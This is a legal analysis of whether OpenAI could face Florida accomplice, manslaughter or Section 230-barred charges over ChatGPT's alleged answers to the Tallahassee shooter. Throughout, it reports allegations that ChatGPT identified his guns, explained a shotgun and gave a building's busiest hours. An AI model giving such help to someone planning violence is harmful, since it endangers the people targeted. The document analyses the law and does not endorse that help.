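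Under *Hansen*, the First Amendment adds little to OpenAI's defence against the charge Uthmeier described in April. Florida's jury instruction on principals already requires a conscious intent that the crime be done. If prosecutors prove that somebody at OpenAI had that intent, the answers lose their First Amendment protection; otherwise, Florida law alone prevents a conviction.

The Constitution would matter if a Florida judge were inclined to relax the intent requirement. *People v. Lauria*, a California case about an answering service that passed on messages for a fee, suggested that a supplier's knowledge might be enough when the crime is grave. But the court did not treat it as a free speech case. OpenAI could cite *Hansen* to argue that the Constitution requires proof of purpose when the help consists entirely of information.

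### A manual for contract killers

The publisher case closest to OpenAI's is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. Paladin Press published *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* in 1983, by an author using the name Rex Feral. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* says the book began as a crime novel by a writer some believe to be a Florida woman.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes how James Perry used the 130-page book to prepare for a career as a contract killer. In March 1993 he murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Silver Spring, Maryland. Lawrence Horn, Mildred's former husband and Trevor's father, had hired him, hoping to inherit the money Trevor had received for a medical injury. Perry followed the manual's instructions on matters from choosing a weapon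 to leaving no evidence. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

Paladin then stipulated (formally admitted, so that the court could treat it as true) that it had "intended and had knowledge" that criminals would use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire. Taylor's *A Constitutional Suicide Pact?* quotes the stipulation, which applied only to Paladin's request for judgment without a trial. Paladin was gambling that it could win even on those facts, which would have established that the First Amendment protects a publisher regardless of what it wants its readers to do.

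The gamble worked in the trial court, where the judge applied *Brandenburg* and found that the book did not incite anyone to immediate violence. On 10 November 1997 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed him in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*. It held that the First Amendment does not protect speech that amounts to aiding and abetting a crime, at least where the speaker has the specific purpose of helping and gives detailed instructions. The judges thought *Brandenburg* protected abstract advocacy, not a step-by-step guide. IRIS Merlin notes in its summary that selling the book to the public, instead of advising Perry personally, did not help Paladin's case.

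That last point means OpenAI can't avoid liability merely by saying that ChatGPT would have given anyone the same answer. ChatGPT's answers were also more personal than Paladin's manual. Perry had to apply general instructions to his own victims, while ChatGPT allegedly identified Ikner's guns from photographs and gave the busy hours of a particular building.

But Paladin had agreed, for the sake of argument, that it wanted to help murderers, which limits what *Rice* proves about a publisher's liability for a reader's murders. Florida's prosecutors have least evidence of that intent, and OpenAI will not admit it, since its position is that ChatGPT merely gave factual answers and encouraged nothing illegal.

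A prosecutor could answer that the Fourth Circuit didn't rely on the stipulation alone. The judges also said a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent without it from four kinds of evidence: the book's declared purpose was to teach murder, it glorified contract killing throughout, Paladin advertised it in similar terms, and a jury could find that it had no genuine use except crime. This part of the opinion is more useful to Uthmeier than the stipulation because it shows how prosecutors might prove intent against a company that denies it.

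None of the four fits OpenAI well. It presents ChatGPT as a general assistant and forbids its use for violence. Joshi's allegation that ChatGPT inflamed Ikner's delusions comes closest to glorification, but her complaint quotes no answer that praises killing. Hundreds of millions of people find genuine uses for ChatGPT every week. A company would be in Paladin's position if it sold a chatbot as a planning tool for assassins, but not merely because a user turned the chatbot to that purpose.

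One passage in the opinion could help OpenAI. The judges accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes forbid liability based only on foreseeing, or even knowing, that somebody could misuse information. The current case against OpenAI can fairly be described that way: the company knew that some users might be dangerous and answered questions anyway. The judges also expected that a court would almost never find the necessary intent in a newspaper, a broadcaster or a film producer.

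Soon after the ruling, Seth Berlin, a lawyer who had worked on Paladin's brief, criticized it in *Fourth Circuit Panel Reverses Judgment for Hit Man Publisher* (Berlin, 1997). He argued that the decision shrank *Brandenburg* to a narrow category and made a speaker's rights depend on his intent, which could deter people from publishing many kinds of material. Berlin had an obvious interest in the case, but his worry is sensible. A publisher who must prove what he was thinking to a jury that sympathizes with a murdered child may prefer not to publish. The Supreme Court has since made intent central too, in *Hansen*, so Berlin's objection is less likely to succeed now than in 1997.

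The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, and the company settled in May 1999, shortly before the trial, so no jury ever decided what Paladin had intended. Its insurer paid the families several million dollars, and Paladin agreed to stop selling the book and destroy its remaining copies. Some years later, the law professor Eugene Volokh said in a talk at Harvard that a Google search still turned up about eight copies of *Hit Man*, according to the Berkman Center's *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech*.

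*Rice* was a civil case decided under Maryland law, and a Florida judge can disregard it. It would probably still come up in the argument, because so few courts have decided whether information alone can make a publisher responsible for murder.

### Assisting, advising and encouraging: two Minnesota cases

Minnesota has convicted a corporation of assisting a suicide, based on information that its volunteers gave to one person. Before the trial, the state's highest court had to decide how much of the assisted-suicide law was constitutional.

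It did so in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman, befriended depressed people and advised them on how to kill themselves. Two of them, Mark Drybrough in England and Nadia Kajouji in Canada, died. Minnesota law punished anyone who "advises, encourages, or assists" another person's suicide, and a judge had convicted him of advising and encouraging.

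The Minnesota Supreme Court struck out "advises" and "encourages" because those words covered people who merely express a view, such as a man who tells a dying friend that he would understand a decision to end his life. The court kept "assists", which it took to mean giving someone what they need to carry out a suicide. It held that words alone can assist if they instruct a particular person in how to do it.

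The trial judge then convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough and attempting to assist Kajouji. In 2015 an appeals court upheld the conviction over Drybrough's death but threw out the one over Kajouji's because the state had not proved enough about the help. Melchert-Dinkel's terrible motives and his deliberate search for suicidal strangers were not enough to sustain that conviction.

The corporation was Final Exit Network, a non-profit group that advises people who want to end their lives. Doreen Dunn, a Minnesota woman who had lived with chronic pain for years, died in 2007 after applying to the group for help. In 2015 a jury convicted the group itself of assisting her suicide and interfering with the scene of her death, and the judge fined it $30,000. An appeals court upheld the conviction the next year and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the information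 the group gave her.

Uthmeier could cite the case to show that a company can commit a serious crime by what it tells someone. But it is a poor match for OpenAI on what the defendant knew. The group's volunteers had reviewed Dunn's application and knew what she intended, and two of them were with her when she died. OpenAI would be in the same position only if its staff had read Ikner's plan, approved it and gone with him to the Student Union.

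Florida's accomplice statute uses verbs much like Minnesota's. "Aids" corresponds to "assists", "abets" is close to "encourages", and "counsels" is close to "advises", since the dictionary Judge Long used in Candie Walker's case defined counsel as advice. If a Florida court applied the Minnesota ruling without changes, it would strike down "counsels" and uphold "aids".

The Minnesota decision shouldn't simply be applied to murder. Suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, so the court could not treat advice about it as an integral part of a crime. Murder is a crime everywhere, and a person who counsels it intending that it happen falls within the exception that *Hansen* describes, so the word "counsels" would almost certainly survive in a murder case.

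The Minnesota ruling would still give a judge reason to read "counsels" narrowly. If the word covered anyone whose advice turned out to be useful to a murderer, whatever the adviser intended, it would include gun-shop assistants, chemistry teachers and people who write campus guides. Minnesota's court struck down "advises" for that sort of overreach. A judge can avoid the problem by reading "counsels" as *Hansen* read "encourages", so that it covers only someone who intends the crime. The First District had already gone further in *Denise Williams vs State of Florida* by requiring a person who counsels to be the instigator or driving force.

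"Aids" is still his safest verb. The Minnesota judges counted instructions on method as "assists", and ChatGPT's explanation of how to use a gun would naturally count too. But they also required that the help enable the act, and it would be hard to show that the lunchtime hours of a building Ikner already knew enabled the shooting. Florida's jury instruction requires less, because help that assists is enough even if it doesn't enable the act.

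### Volokh's categories and Banzhaf's prediction

Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* gives the fullest account of the general problem of speech that helps people commit crimes. It starts with how much ordinary publishing fits that description. A chemistry textbook can help a bomb-maker, a realistic thriller can teach a burglar to pick locks, and a newspaper that names a witness may help the defendant find and kill her. Volokh wrote in 2004 that the Supreme Court had never squarely confronted whether such speech needs its own First Amendment exception.

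Volokh calls most of this information dual-use, because law-abiding people want it too. He is sceptical of making protection depend entirely on the speaker's purpose, because juries have to guess at it and may guess from the speaker's politics or manner. He would generally protect publishing dual-use facts. His main exceptions are speech to particular people whom the speaker knows to be criminals, facts with hardly any lawful use (such as other people's computer passwords), and information that could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear weapon.

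The last two exceptions don't apply to what ChatGPT told Ikner. Information about lunch hours and operating guns has many lawful uses, and a shooting, however terrible, doesn't cause harm on the required scale. The exception for speech to known criminals comes closer. ChatGPT was answering one man in private, so the comparison with a book on a public shelf, which would help OpenAI, is weaker. Refusing Ikner an answer would not have taken the information away from anyone else. But the exception requires the speaker to know about the listener, and no one at OpenAI was reading the conversation.

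A federal law that Volokh cites makes nearly the same distinction. It punishes people who distribute bomb-making information if they intend it to be used for a crime, or if they give it to a particular person knowing that he intends to use it for one. Knowledge is enough in the second situation because the speaker knows the particular criminal. If Florida had such a law for advice about shootings, prosecutors would still need to show that OpenAI knew Ikner intended to commit a crime.

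Volokh takes a similar view of chatbots. He told Bloomberg Government in October 2025 that creators shouldn't have to fear a jury's verdict over harm committed "only by a tiny fraction of the audience." He was talking about lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, but the remark applies at least as well to OpenAI's case.

John Banzhaf, another law professor at George Washington University, expects free-speech defences to fail in the suits over the Tallahassee shooting. He told The College Fix (2026) that the publishers of a murder manual (he must mean Paladin) had tried the same defence without success. He thinks software capable of so much analysis should have recognised why Ikner was asking. He also believes juries worried about big technology companies may return large verdicts.

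Banzhaf's prediction may well be right for the civil suits, particularly for claims about missing alarms, which depend less on the content of any answer. *Rice* doesn't support it as strongly as he suggests, because "should have recognised" describes negligence, while Paladin had conceded intent. He also warns that a criminal case would be much harder to prove.

### Free speech and the lesser charge

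The First Amendment could help OpenAI more against a manslaughter charge than against a charge of being an accomplice to murder. The accomplice charge already requires proof of intent, but a manslaughter charge based on ChatGPT's answers could punish speech without proof that anyone intended harm or even noticed the risk.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) suggests that this may be too little. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted messages to a musician, some of them frightening, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state had to prove at least recklessness. The First Amendment does not protect threats, but the Court still required a guilty state of mind so that people would not censor themselves for fear of crossing the line by mistake. OpenAI could reasonably ask for at least as much protection for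 answers to questions about guns. The Court has not extended the rule that far, and a Florida judge might confine it to threats.

In one well-known case, recklessness was enough to convict someone whose words contributed to a death. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter because, in 2014, she had pressed her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to go through with his suicide when he hesitated. The state's highest court rejected her First Amendment defence, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was doing. If a prosecutor had logs in which ChatGPT pushed a wavering Ikner towards the Student Union, he could make good use of her case, but he would still have to show that someone at OpenAI was reckless.

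Prosecutors might avoid most of these problems by leaving the answers out of the charge. They could accuse OpenAI of running a service without a working system for flagging dangerous conversations, and present the conversation only as evidence that it should have been flagged. Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia* between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it. Goldman calls that line illusory, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app said. He has a point where the alleged defect is that ChatGPT answered at all. But a failure to send a conversation to a human reviewer is easier to separate from speech, since the reviewer could have called the police without changing ChatGPT's answers.

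## Federal immunity for online services: California's case against Backpage

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else supplies. If it covers ChatGPT's answers to Ikner, a Florida judge might have to dismiss a charge based on them, even if prosecutors could show that somebody at OpenAI wanted the attack to happen. In 2016, a California judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss state pimping charges against the people who ran Backpage.

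### The rule and its exceptions

The central sentence of Section 230 forbids treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". If a man posts a death threat on Facebook, a state can prosecute him, but it generally can't prosecute Facebook as though the company had made the threat. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Jane Doe v. America Online, Inc* (2001) traces the law to a 1995 New York ruling against the online service Prodigy. The judge had treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post because the company screened its message boards. Congress wanted to undo the effect of this ruling, which left a service that tried to remove bad material worse off than one that did nothing.

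One exception to Section 230 is headed "No effect on criminal law", but it preserves only federal criminal law, so it would not cover state charges brought by Uthmeier. Other exceptions cover intellectual property, the privacy of communications and, since 2018, sex trafficking. In general, states may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but "no liability may be imposed" under a state law that is inconsistent with it.

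The digital rights group EFF (2018) reads this as a bar on state criminal liability as well as civil liability. The sex-trafficking exception supports that reading. PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* summarises the exception as letting states bring certain criminal charges related to trafficking. Congress would hardly have needed to add it if states could already bring any criminal charge. Congress has made no such exception for murder or manslaughter.

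A federal prosecutor could therefore ignore Section 230, but Uthmeier would have to overcome it. He can't easily hand the case to federal prosecutors, because murder on a university campus is ordinarily a state crime.

### California's two attempts to prosecute Backpage

In 2013 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, signed a letter telling Congress that Section 230 "prevents State and local law enforcement agencies from prosecuting" Backpage. Goldman (2016) points out in *Backpage Executives Defeat Pimping Charges Per Section 230* that Harris's office prosecuted Backpage's executives anyway three years later. It charged Carl Ferrer, the chief executive, with pimping, including the pimping of minors, and charged him and two shareholders, Michael Lacey and James Larkin, with conspiracy.

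Judge Michael Bowman of the Sacramento County Superior Court dismissed every charge in *People of the State of California v. Carl Ferrer* (2016). He accepted that speech furthering human trafficking has no constitutional protection. He had to decide whether the defendants had only hosted other people's advertisements or had created some of the content themselves.

Prosecutors said the defendants had created content on two sister sites. Backpage's staff had taken photographs and phone numbers from escort advertisements and used them to fill a directory called EvilEmpire and a dating site called BigCity. They added a line to each BigCity profile, such as "Interested in Men". Judge Bowman considered this republication with light editing, because the added line was consistent with the advertisement and did nothing to make it illegal. He wrote that to find out who is liable for a statement, "one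 must trace the pedigree of the statement", and he traced these statements to the advertisers.

Bowman also rejected the argument that Backpage lost its immunity by knowing what the advertisements were for. He followed a federal appeals court that had considered similar claims against Backpage and held that its motives made no difference, because the case still rested on its decisions about publishing other people's words. In accomplice law, by contrast, the helper's state of mind is usually the main issue. If ChatGPT's answers count as someone else's information, then under Bowman's reasoning Uthmeier could not save the charge by proving what people at OpenAI knew and wanted, which is the evidence he most needs.

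The attorney general's office filed a new 40-count complaint the same month. In *People v. Ferrer*, Judge Lawrence Brown of the Sacramento County Superior Court dismissed fifteen of the counts: all the pimping charges and two money laundering counts that depended on prostitution. *Backpage Executives Must Face Money Laundering Charges Despite Section 230* (Goldman, 2017) dates the ruling to August 2017.

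The other 25 charges, which accused the defendants of laundering money obtained through bank and wire fraud, survived. The defendants had allegedly used shell companies and misleading billing descriptions to trick payment processors into handling Backpage's transactions. These alleged lies were the defendants' own rather than their advertisers', and Brown held that immunity does not protect a provider from prosecution for its own crimes, as opposed to its customers' crimes. In April 2018 Ferrer pleaded guilty to one charge of conspiracy and three of money laundering, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces Guilty Plea by Backpage.com CEO Carl Ferrer* (2018).

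Brown gave no weight to Backpage's practice of deleting incriminating words from advertisements, because the deletions did not change what the advertisers were offering. Federal prosecutors later used the same practice as evidence of intent and won convictions. Brown ended by writing that online services have immunity from "both federal and state prosecutions", but the statute plainly gives them no immunity from federal prosecution.

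Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's civil suit has more in common with the counts against Backpage that survived. It relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and OpenAI can't say that somebody else wrote its marketing. A murder charge based on what ChatGPT told Ikner would depend on whether the answers were OpenAI's own words or someone else's.

### Florida's own ruling

Florida's courts must follow *Doe v. America Online*, unlike the rulings of two trial judges in Sacramento. In 1994 Richard Lee Russell lured an eleven-year-old boy into sexual activity, recorded it, and used America Online (AOL) chat rooms to market the pictures and tapes. The boy's mother sued AOL, alleging that it had broken Florida's criminal laws on obscenity and computer pornography by letting Russell advertise, and that it had neither warned him nor suspended his account despite complaints.

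The Supreme Court of Florida ruled 4–3 for AOL. The majority held that Section 230 overrides Florida law when a plaintiff accuses an online service of negligently distributing a user's material, even if distributing it would violate a Florida criminal statute. Justice Fred Lewis dissented. He thought Congress had meant to protect services that screen in good faith, not one that knew what a particular customer was doing and did nothing to stop him, and he called the result "carte blanche immunity for wrongful conduct".

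Uthmeier could argue that *Doe* covers only civil negligence. The Florida District Court of Appeal's *John Doe v. Soothe, Inc* (2024) italicized "negligence" when it quoted the decision. But the majority in *Doe* also said that Section 230 bars "any actions", and another Florida appeal panel repeated that phrase in 2024. That panel cited a 2023 decision of the First District, whose rulings bind trial judges in Tallahassee, for the statement that "Section 230 clearly preempts Florida law". Courts are more likely to adopt the broad reading, because nothing in the text of Section 230 limits its protection to negligence claims.

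A manslaughter charge against OpenAI for failing to notice Ikner's messages and call the police would not treat the company as having published them to anyone, because he sent them only to ChatGPT. *Doe* also involved an alleged failure to act on warning signs, since AOL was said to have ignored complaints about Russell. But AOL carried Russell's messages to other people, and those messages did the harm.

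### Whose information ChatGPT provides

Section 230, the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The phrase "in part" is a serious problem for OpenAI, which would lose immunity even if it shared responsibility for an answer with the websites its model learned from.

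Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks its immunity does not cover a company whose chatbot creates the content, but the question is still hotly debated, according to Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, saying that AI that can write poetry goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark is only a hint at the answer.

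Gorsuch was borrowing from the law's definition of an "access software provider", which includes makers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or reorganise it. OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT fairly well. When Ikner asked about the Student Union, ChatGPT arguably digested what other people had written about the building and summarised it for him. This argument would fit OpenAI's public position that its answers contained facts available elsewhere.

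The definition is only of limited help to OpenAI, though. It helps establish which businesses count as online services, but immunity also requires that the information come from somebody else. A newspaper's website is an online service, but the newspaper is liable for the articles its own reporters write.

Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* considers a similar argument, that chatbots merely "remix" their training data. It responds with Eugene Volokh's point that people also make sentences by rearranging words and patterns they have met before, and nobody thinks this excuses them from liability for defamation.

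A better comparison for OpenAI is Yelp's star rating. Bowman relied on a federal appeals decision that Yelp kept its immunity when it added stars to a user's review, because a neutral tool produced the rating from what users had supplied. ChatGPT also turns other people's material into something new. But unlike a star rating, which comes from the customers who chose the stars, the words of a ChatGPT answer usually can't be traced to any particular author. A judge looking for the source of ChatGPT's estimate of how many deaths bring national coverage would probably trace it no further than OpenAI.

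Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* makes a case for protecting generative AI. It draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court treated the platforms' recommendation software as passive. However, that software recommended videos other people had made, and the Court was not deciding whether Section 230 protected the platforms. The second part of *The Pipe, Not the Posts* also warns that a platform can put its immunity as a neutral publisher at risk.

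No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 protects a general chatbot's answers, but recent decisions on related services favour Uthmeier. In March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*, a court rejected Facebook's Section 230 defence because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. The defence succeeded the same month in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs had complained about algorithms that amplified content. The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost anyway, because federal securities law overrode their claims (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The advertisers in *Bouck* had at least started the advertisements, whereas ChatGPT wrote the whole of each answer to Ikner's questions and photographs.

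A company may also lose the immunity by compiling facts from other sources. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a court treated LiveRamp as the content provider of dossiers about individuals that it allegedly compiled for sale. The facts in such dossiers come from elsewhere, as OpenAI says its facts did.

OpenAI would also have difficulty combining Section 230 with its free-speech defence. If it says the answers were its own protected speech, a judge will ask how they can also be information that somebody else provided. It could avoid the contradiction by relying instead on its users' right to receive information, but that would not show that anyone else wrote the answers.

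### Whether OpenAI has raised Section 230

OpenAI does not appear to have relied on Section 230 in the Florida suits so far. Law360's summaries of OpenAI's September motion and of Joshi's argument about free speech do not mention the law, but they are short accounts of long filings, which may still raise the defence. Agraz's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Joshi's suit argues in advance that OpenAI should not receive the immunity.

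Character.AI did not claim Section 230 immunity when Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death, and a commentator told Fortune (2025) that this was a sign that some companies doubt the defence would work for chatbots. However, OpenAI reportedly listed Section 230 among its defences in November 2025 to a California suit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine. Even if OpenAI left the defence out of the Florida civil suits, it could still raise it against a criminal charge.

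The timing of a Section 230 defence could matter almost as much as its strength. Bowman and Brown both treated the law as a bar to prosecution, which let them dismiss charges before trial. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and gives no immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230* page on the website Techdirt calls this a huge change, because the law's main benefit had been to end weak cases early. The ruling doesn't bind Florida's courts. If they adopted it for criminal cases, OpenAI might have to stand trial to benefit from the defence.

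### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could also protect OpenAI by passing a new law that displaces state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The House version would not have protected OpenAI from Florida's criminal investigation, because it exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties.

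President Donald Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with onerous AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so OpenAI could not use this one as a defence to a criminal charge. The order also targets laws written for AI, while section 777.011 is a general law on accomplices.

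The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress are harder to apply to Uthmeier's theory. They would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws against AI developers, which describes the statutes on murder, manslaughter and accomplices. But they would also stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, which fairly describes what Uthmeier wants to do. Congress does not appear to have enacted either recommendation by early December 2026.

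If Congress gave AI developers similar immunity, the new law might apply to the Tallahassee shooting. Russell committed his crimes in 1994, two years before Section 230 existed, but the boy's mother did not sue until 1997. The Supreme Court of Florida held that the immunity applied to her suit because the words "no cause of action may be brought" cover any case filed after the law took effect. If Congress used similar words about AI developers, Uthmeier could lose a case over the April 2025 shooting by waiting until after Ikner's trial to file it.

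## Florida's 2026 proposal for a new crime

The new crime that Uthmeier proposed on 8 September 2026 would apply only to future conduct, because Florida's legislature cannot make OpenAI guilty retroactively, although Congress could retroactively protect the company from prosecution. The proposal still matters to the Tallahassee investigation because OpenAI's lawyers can ask why he needs a new law if existing law already covers the company.

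### What Uthmeier proposed

At a press conference in Tampa, Uthmeier promised "criminal sanctions for these companies when their chatbots break the law". Reynolds (2026) reports in *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* that if an AI product took part in a crime, its owner, its distributor and any company controlling it could all be liable. The main targets would be companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. A convicted company could face heavy fines, payments to victims and a monitor who would check its conduct for the court. Espy reports that a court could also suspend the company's business.

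According to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*, practical control under the bill includes making a system available to users in Florida. If so, the bill could cover a bank that puts a chatbot built on OpenAI's model on its website, or a university that buys ChatGPT for its students, even though neither can retrain the model.

*Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Uthmeier had not drafted a bill. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) adds that his office did not say what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. This omission matters most because intent is the weakest part of the existing case against OpenAI.

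It is also unclear how prosecutors would decide that a product had "participated" in a crime, as FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* points out. Its report uses "aid or abet", while State AG Report uses the much broader "involved". If ChatGPT answered the Tampa suspect's question about disposing of a body only after the killings, it did not aid the murders but was arguably involved in them.

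In a statement reproduced in MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026), Uthmeier said of AI, "It answers the questions, picks the hour, chooses the place." But in the exchange that Vandana Joshi's complaint quotes, Ikner named the Student Union himself and ChatGPT told him when it was busiest. Uthmeier's office has the full logs, which may show more. A bill would still have to specify whether answering a question about busy hours counts as picking the hour.

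The legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027. Uthmeier said in September that he had spoken to several interested lawmakers, but no bill text or sponsor seems to have appeared by early December. The new leaders of both chambers named AI as a priority (Soule, 2026, *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more*). The new House speaker, Sam Garrison, called for urgency after two years in which Florida had left AI rules to Washington (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*). Neither leader appears to have endorsed creating the new crime.

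### What the proposal implies about section 777.011

In April, Uthmeier said, "There's nothing new about corporations being held liable for criminal conduct," according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Less than five months later, he wanted a new law to punish corporations. OpenAI's lawyers will probably argue that he would not need it if section 777.011 already made the company a principal in Ikner's crimes.

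He can reasonably reply that legislatures often pass laws that overlap with older ones. Existing penalties are also inadequate for a company, and a new law could fix them without changing who is guilty.

Whether the proposal amounts to a larger concession depends on the state of mind the bill requires. If prosecutors still had to prove conscious intent to help a crime, the bill would mostly add penalties. If recklessness or negligence were enough, Uthmeier could hardly call it a clarification, because Florida law requires accomplices to intend the crime.

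His remarks so far have been mixed. Law360 reported in April that he would decide about corporate liability after seeing OpenAI's policies and training materials. In September he was still asking about the company's designs, "What intentionality was there?", which is a question that fits the existing law. He also told reporters that he expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week, so he had not given up on the investigation.

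A judge would probably give the press conference little weight, since it is poor evidence of what legislators meant when they rewrote the accomplice law in 1957. An enacted amendment would count for more. In *Lowry v. Parole and Probation Commission* (1985), the Florida Supreme Court said that judges may treat an amendment passed soon after a dispute about a statute as the legislature's interpretation of the original. Uthmeier could cite *Lowry* if the legislature amended section 777.011 itself. But calling the amendment a clarification would not allow Florida to punish past conduct that the old law did not cover.

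### Why a new crime cannot reach the 2025 shooting

The US Constitution forbids states to pass ex post facto laws, which punish people for conduct that was not a crime when it took place. Florida's constitution contains the same ban. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), Justice Samuel Chase explained that the federal ban also covers laws that increase the punishment for an earlier crime. Florida therefore could not use a 2027 law to convict OpenAI over the 2025 Tallahassee shooting or the Tampa killings of April 2026. If a jury convicted OpenAI of manslaughter over the Tallahassee shooting, the judge could not add the new law's penalties either.

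The ban on retroactive criminal laws exists partly so that people can find out what the law requires before they act. It also stops legislators from criminalizing what an unpopular defendant has already done. Because the ban protects defendants, it would not prevent Congress from giving AI companies immunity for past events.

Judges face a similar limit when they interpret existing statutes. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two Black students stayed at a South Carolina drugstore during a sit-in after the manager asked them to leave. The trespass law prohibited entering after a warning, and the state's highest court extended it to staying. The US Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that interpretation. OpenAI could cite *Bouie* if a Florida judge decided for the first time that section 777.011 covers a company that was merely reckless.

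### How legislators could write the crime

The best way to compare possible versions of the law is to imagine that each had been in force on 17 April 2025.

Under strict liability, prosecutors would not have to prove fault, only that ChatGPT had participated in the shooting. Proof of Joshi's allegation that it explained the shotgun to Ikner minutes beforehand would probably be enough. A business that had merely supplied him with OpenAI's chatbot might also be guilty. Because taking care would not be a defence, a company could be sure of complying only by refusing every question that might help a criminal, or by leaving Florida.

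*Smith v. California* (1959) shows the constitutional problem with strict liability. A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in his shop, even if he did not know its contents. The Supreme Court struck it down because booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books too. Strict liability for chatbots would similarly deprive hunters and novelists of useful answers.

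A negligence law would require proof that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable company. Florida's manslaughter law already covers gross carelessness, but the new crime could cover ordinary carelessness. It could also let prosecutors prove only that ChatGPT participated in the crime, without showing that OpenAI caused the deaths despite Ikner's own decision to shoot. Much the same evidence as in the civil suits might then be enough to convict OpenAI, especially if Joshi is right that ChatGPT had no working alarm.

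To comply, a company would have to test its models and monitor dangerous conversations, but it would not know how much testing was enough until a jury decided. It could object that the law was too vague, and could also cite *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court's ruling that punishing threats requires at least recklessness.

Recklessness would meet the *Counterman* standard, although the Court has not decided whether it is enough for factual answers. Prosecutors would need to show that someone at OpenAI knew of a serious risk and ignored it. For example, a manager might have seen tests in which ChatGPT helped users who were plainly planning violence, and shelved the repair. Nothing made public so far shows that anyone at OpenAI ignored such a risk. Companies could comply by acting on warnings and recording their reasons. However, a company that tests its models carefully will learn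 of more risks, and so have more chances to be reckless, than one that avoids testing. Legislators would therefore need to require the tests too.

Sheppard, the defence lawyer who expects OpenAI's developers to escape accomplice liability, considers a related standard, "reckless indifference to human life". It comes from two Supreme Court cases about accomplices. In one, from Florida, Earl Enmund waited in a car nearby while his companions robbed and killed an elderly couple. Sheppard reads these cases as rules about guilt for murder, but they concerned when a state may execute an accomplice. She is right that the standard doesn't fit the existing case, because it applies to people who have already joined in another felony, though a new statute could drop that requirement.

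If the crime required purpose, OpenAI would not be guilty based on what officials have disclosed. A company would comply as long as it did not want its users to commit crimes, so Uthmeier could hardly ever use the new penalties. But this version would face almost no free-speech objection, because under *United States v. Hansen*, speech intended to bring about a particular crime is unprotected.

Sheppard, who accepts that software cannot want anything, makes the more unusual suggestion that prosecutors rely on "the functional equivalent of a guilty mens rea". They would have to show that a chatbot had full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still produced answers that unequivocally helped with it. This would turn Uthmeier's comparison of the chatbot to a person on the other end of the screen into a legal test. Sheppard leaves open whom the state should punish, but Uthmeier would say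 the company.

In Ikner's case, the result might depend on whether he asked how the country would react to a shooting before or after he asked when the Student Union was busiest. If he asked about the reaction first, jurors might well find that the answer about crowds met her test. Otherwise, they would have to base a finding of knowledge on his earlier messages, and the law would need to specify whether a chatbot counts as knowing a whole year of conversations or only the current one.

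A company would have to make its software recognise a planned crime and refuse to help, which is difficult but can be tested. OpenAI could object, citing *Smith*, that it might be guilty even if every employee had acted carefully. Florida could reply that the bookseller in *Smith* might not have read the book, whereas ChatGPT had processed the whole conversation.

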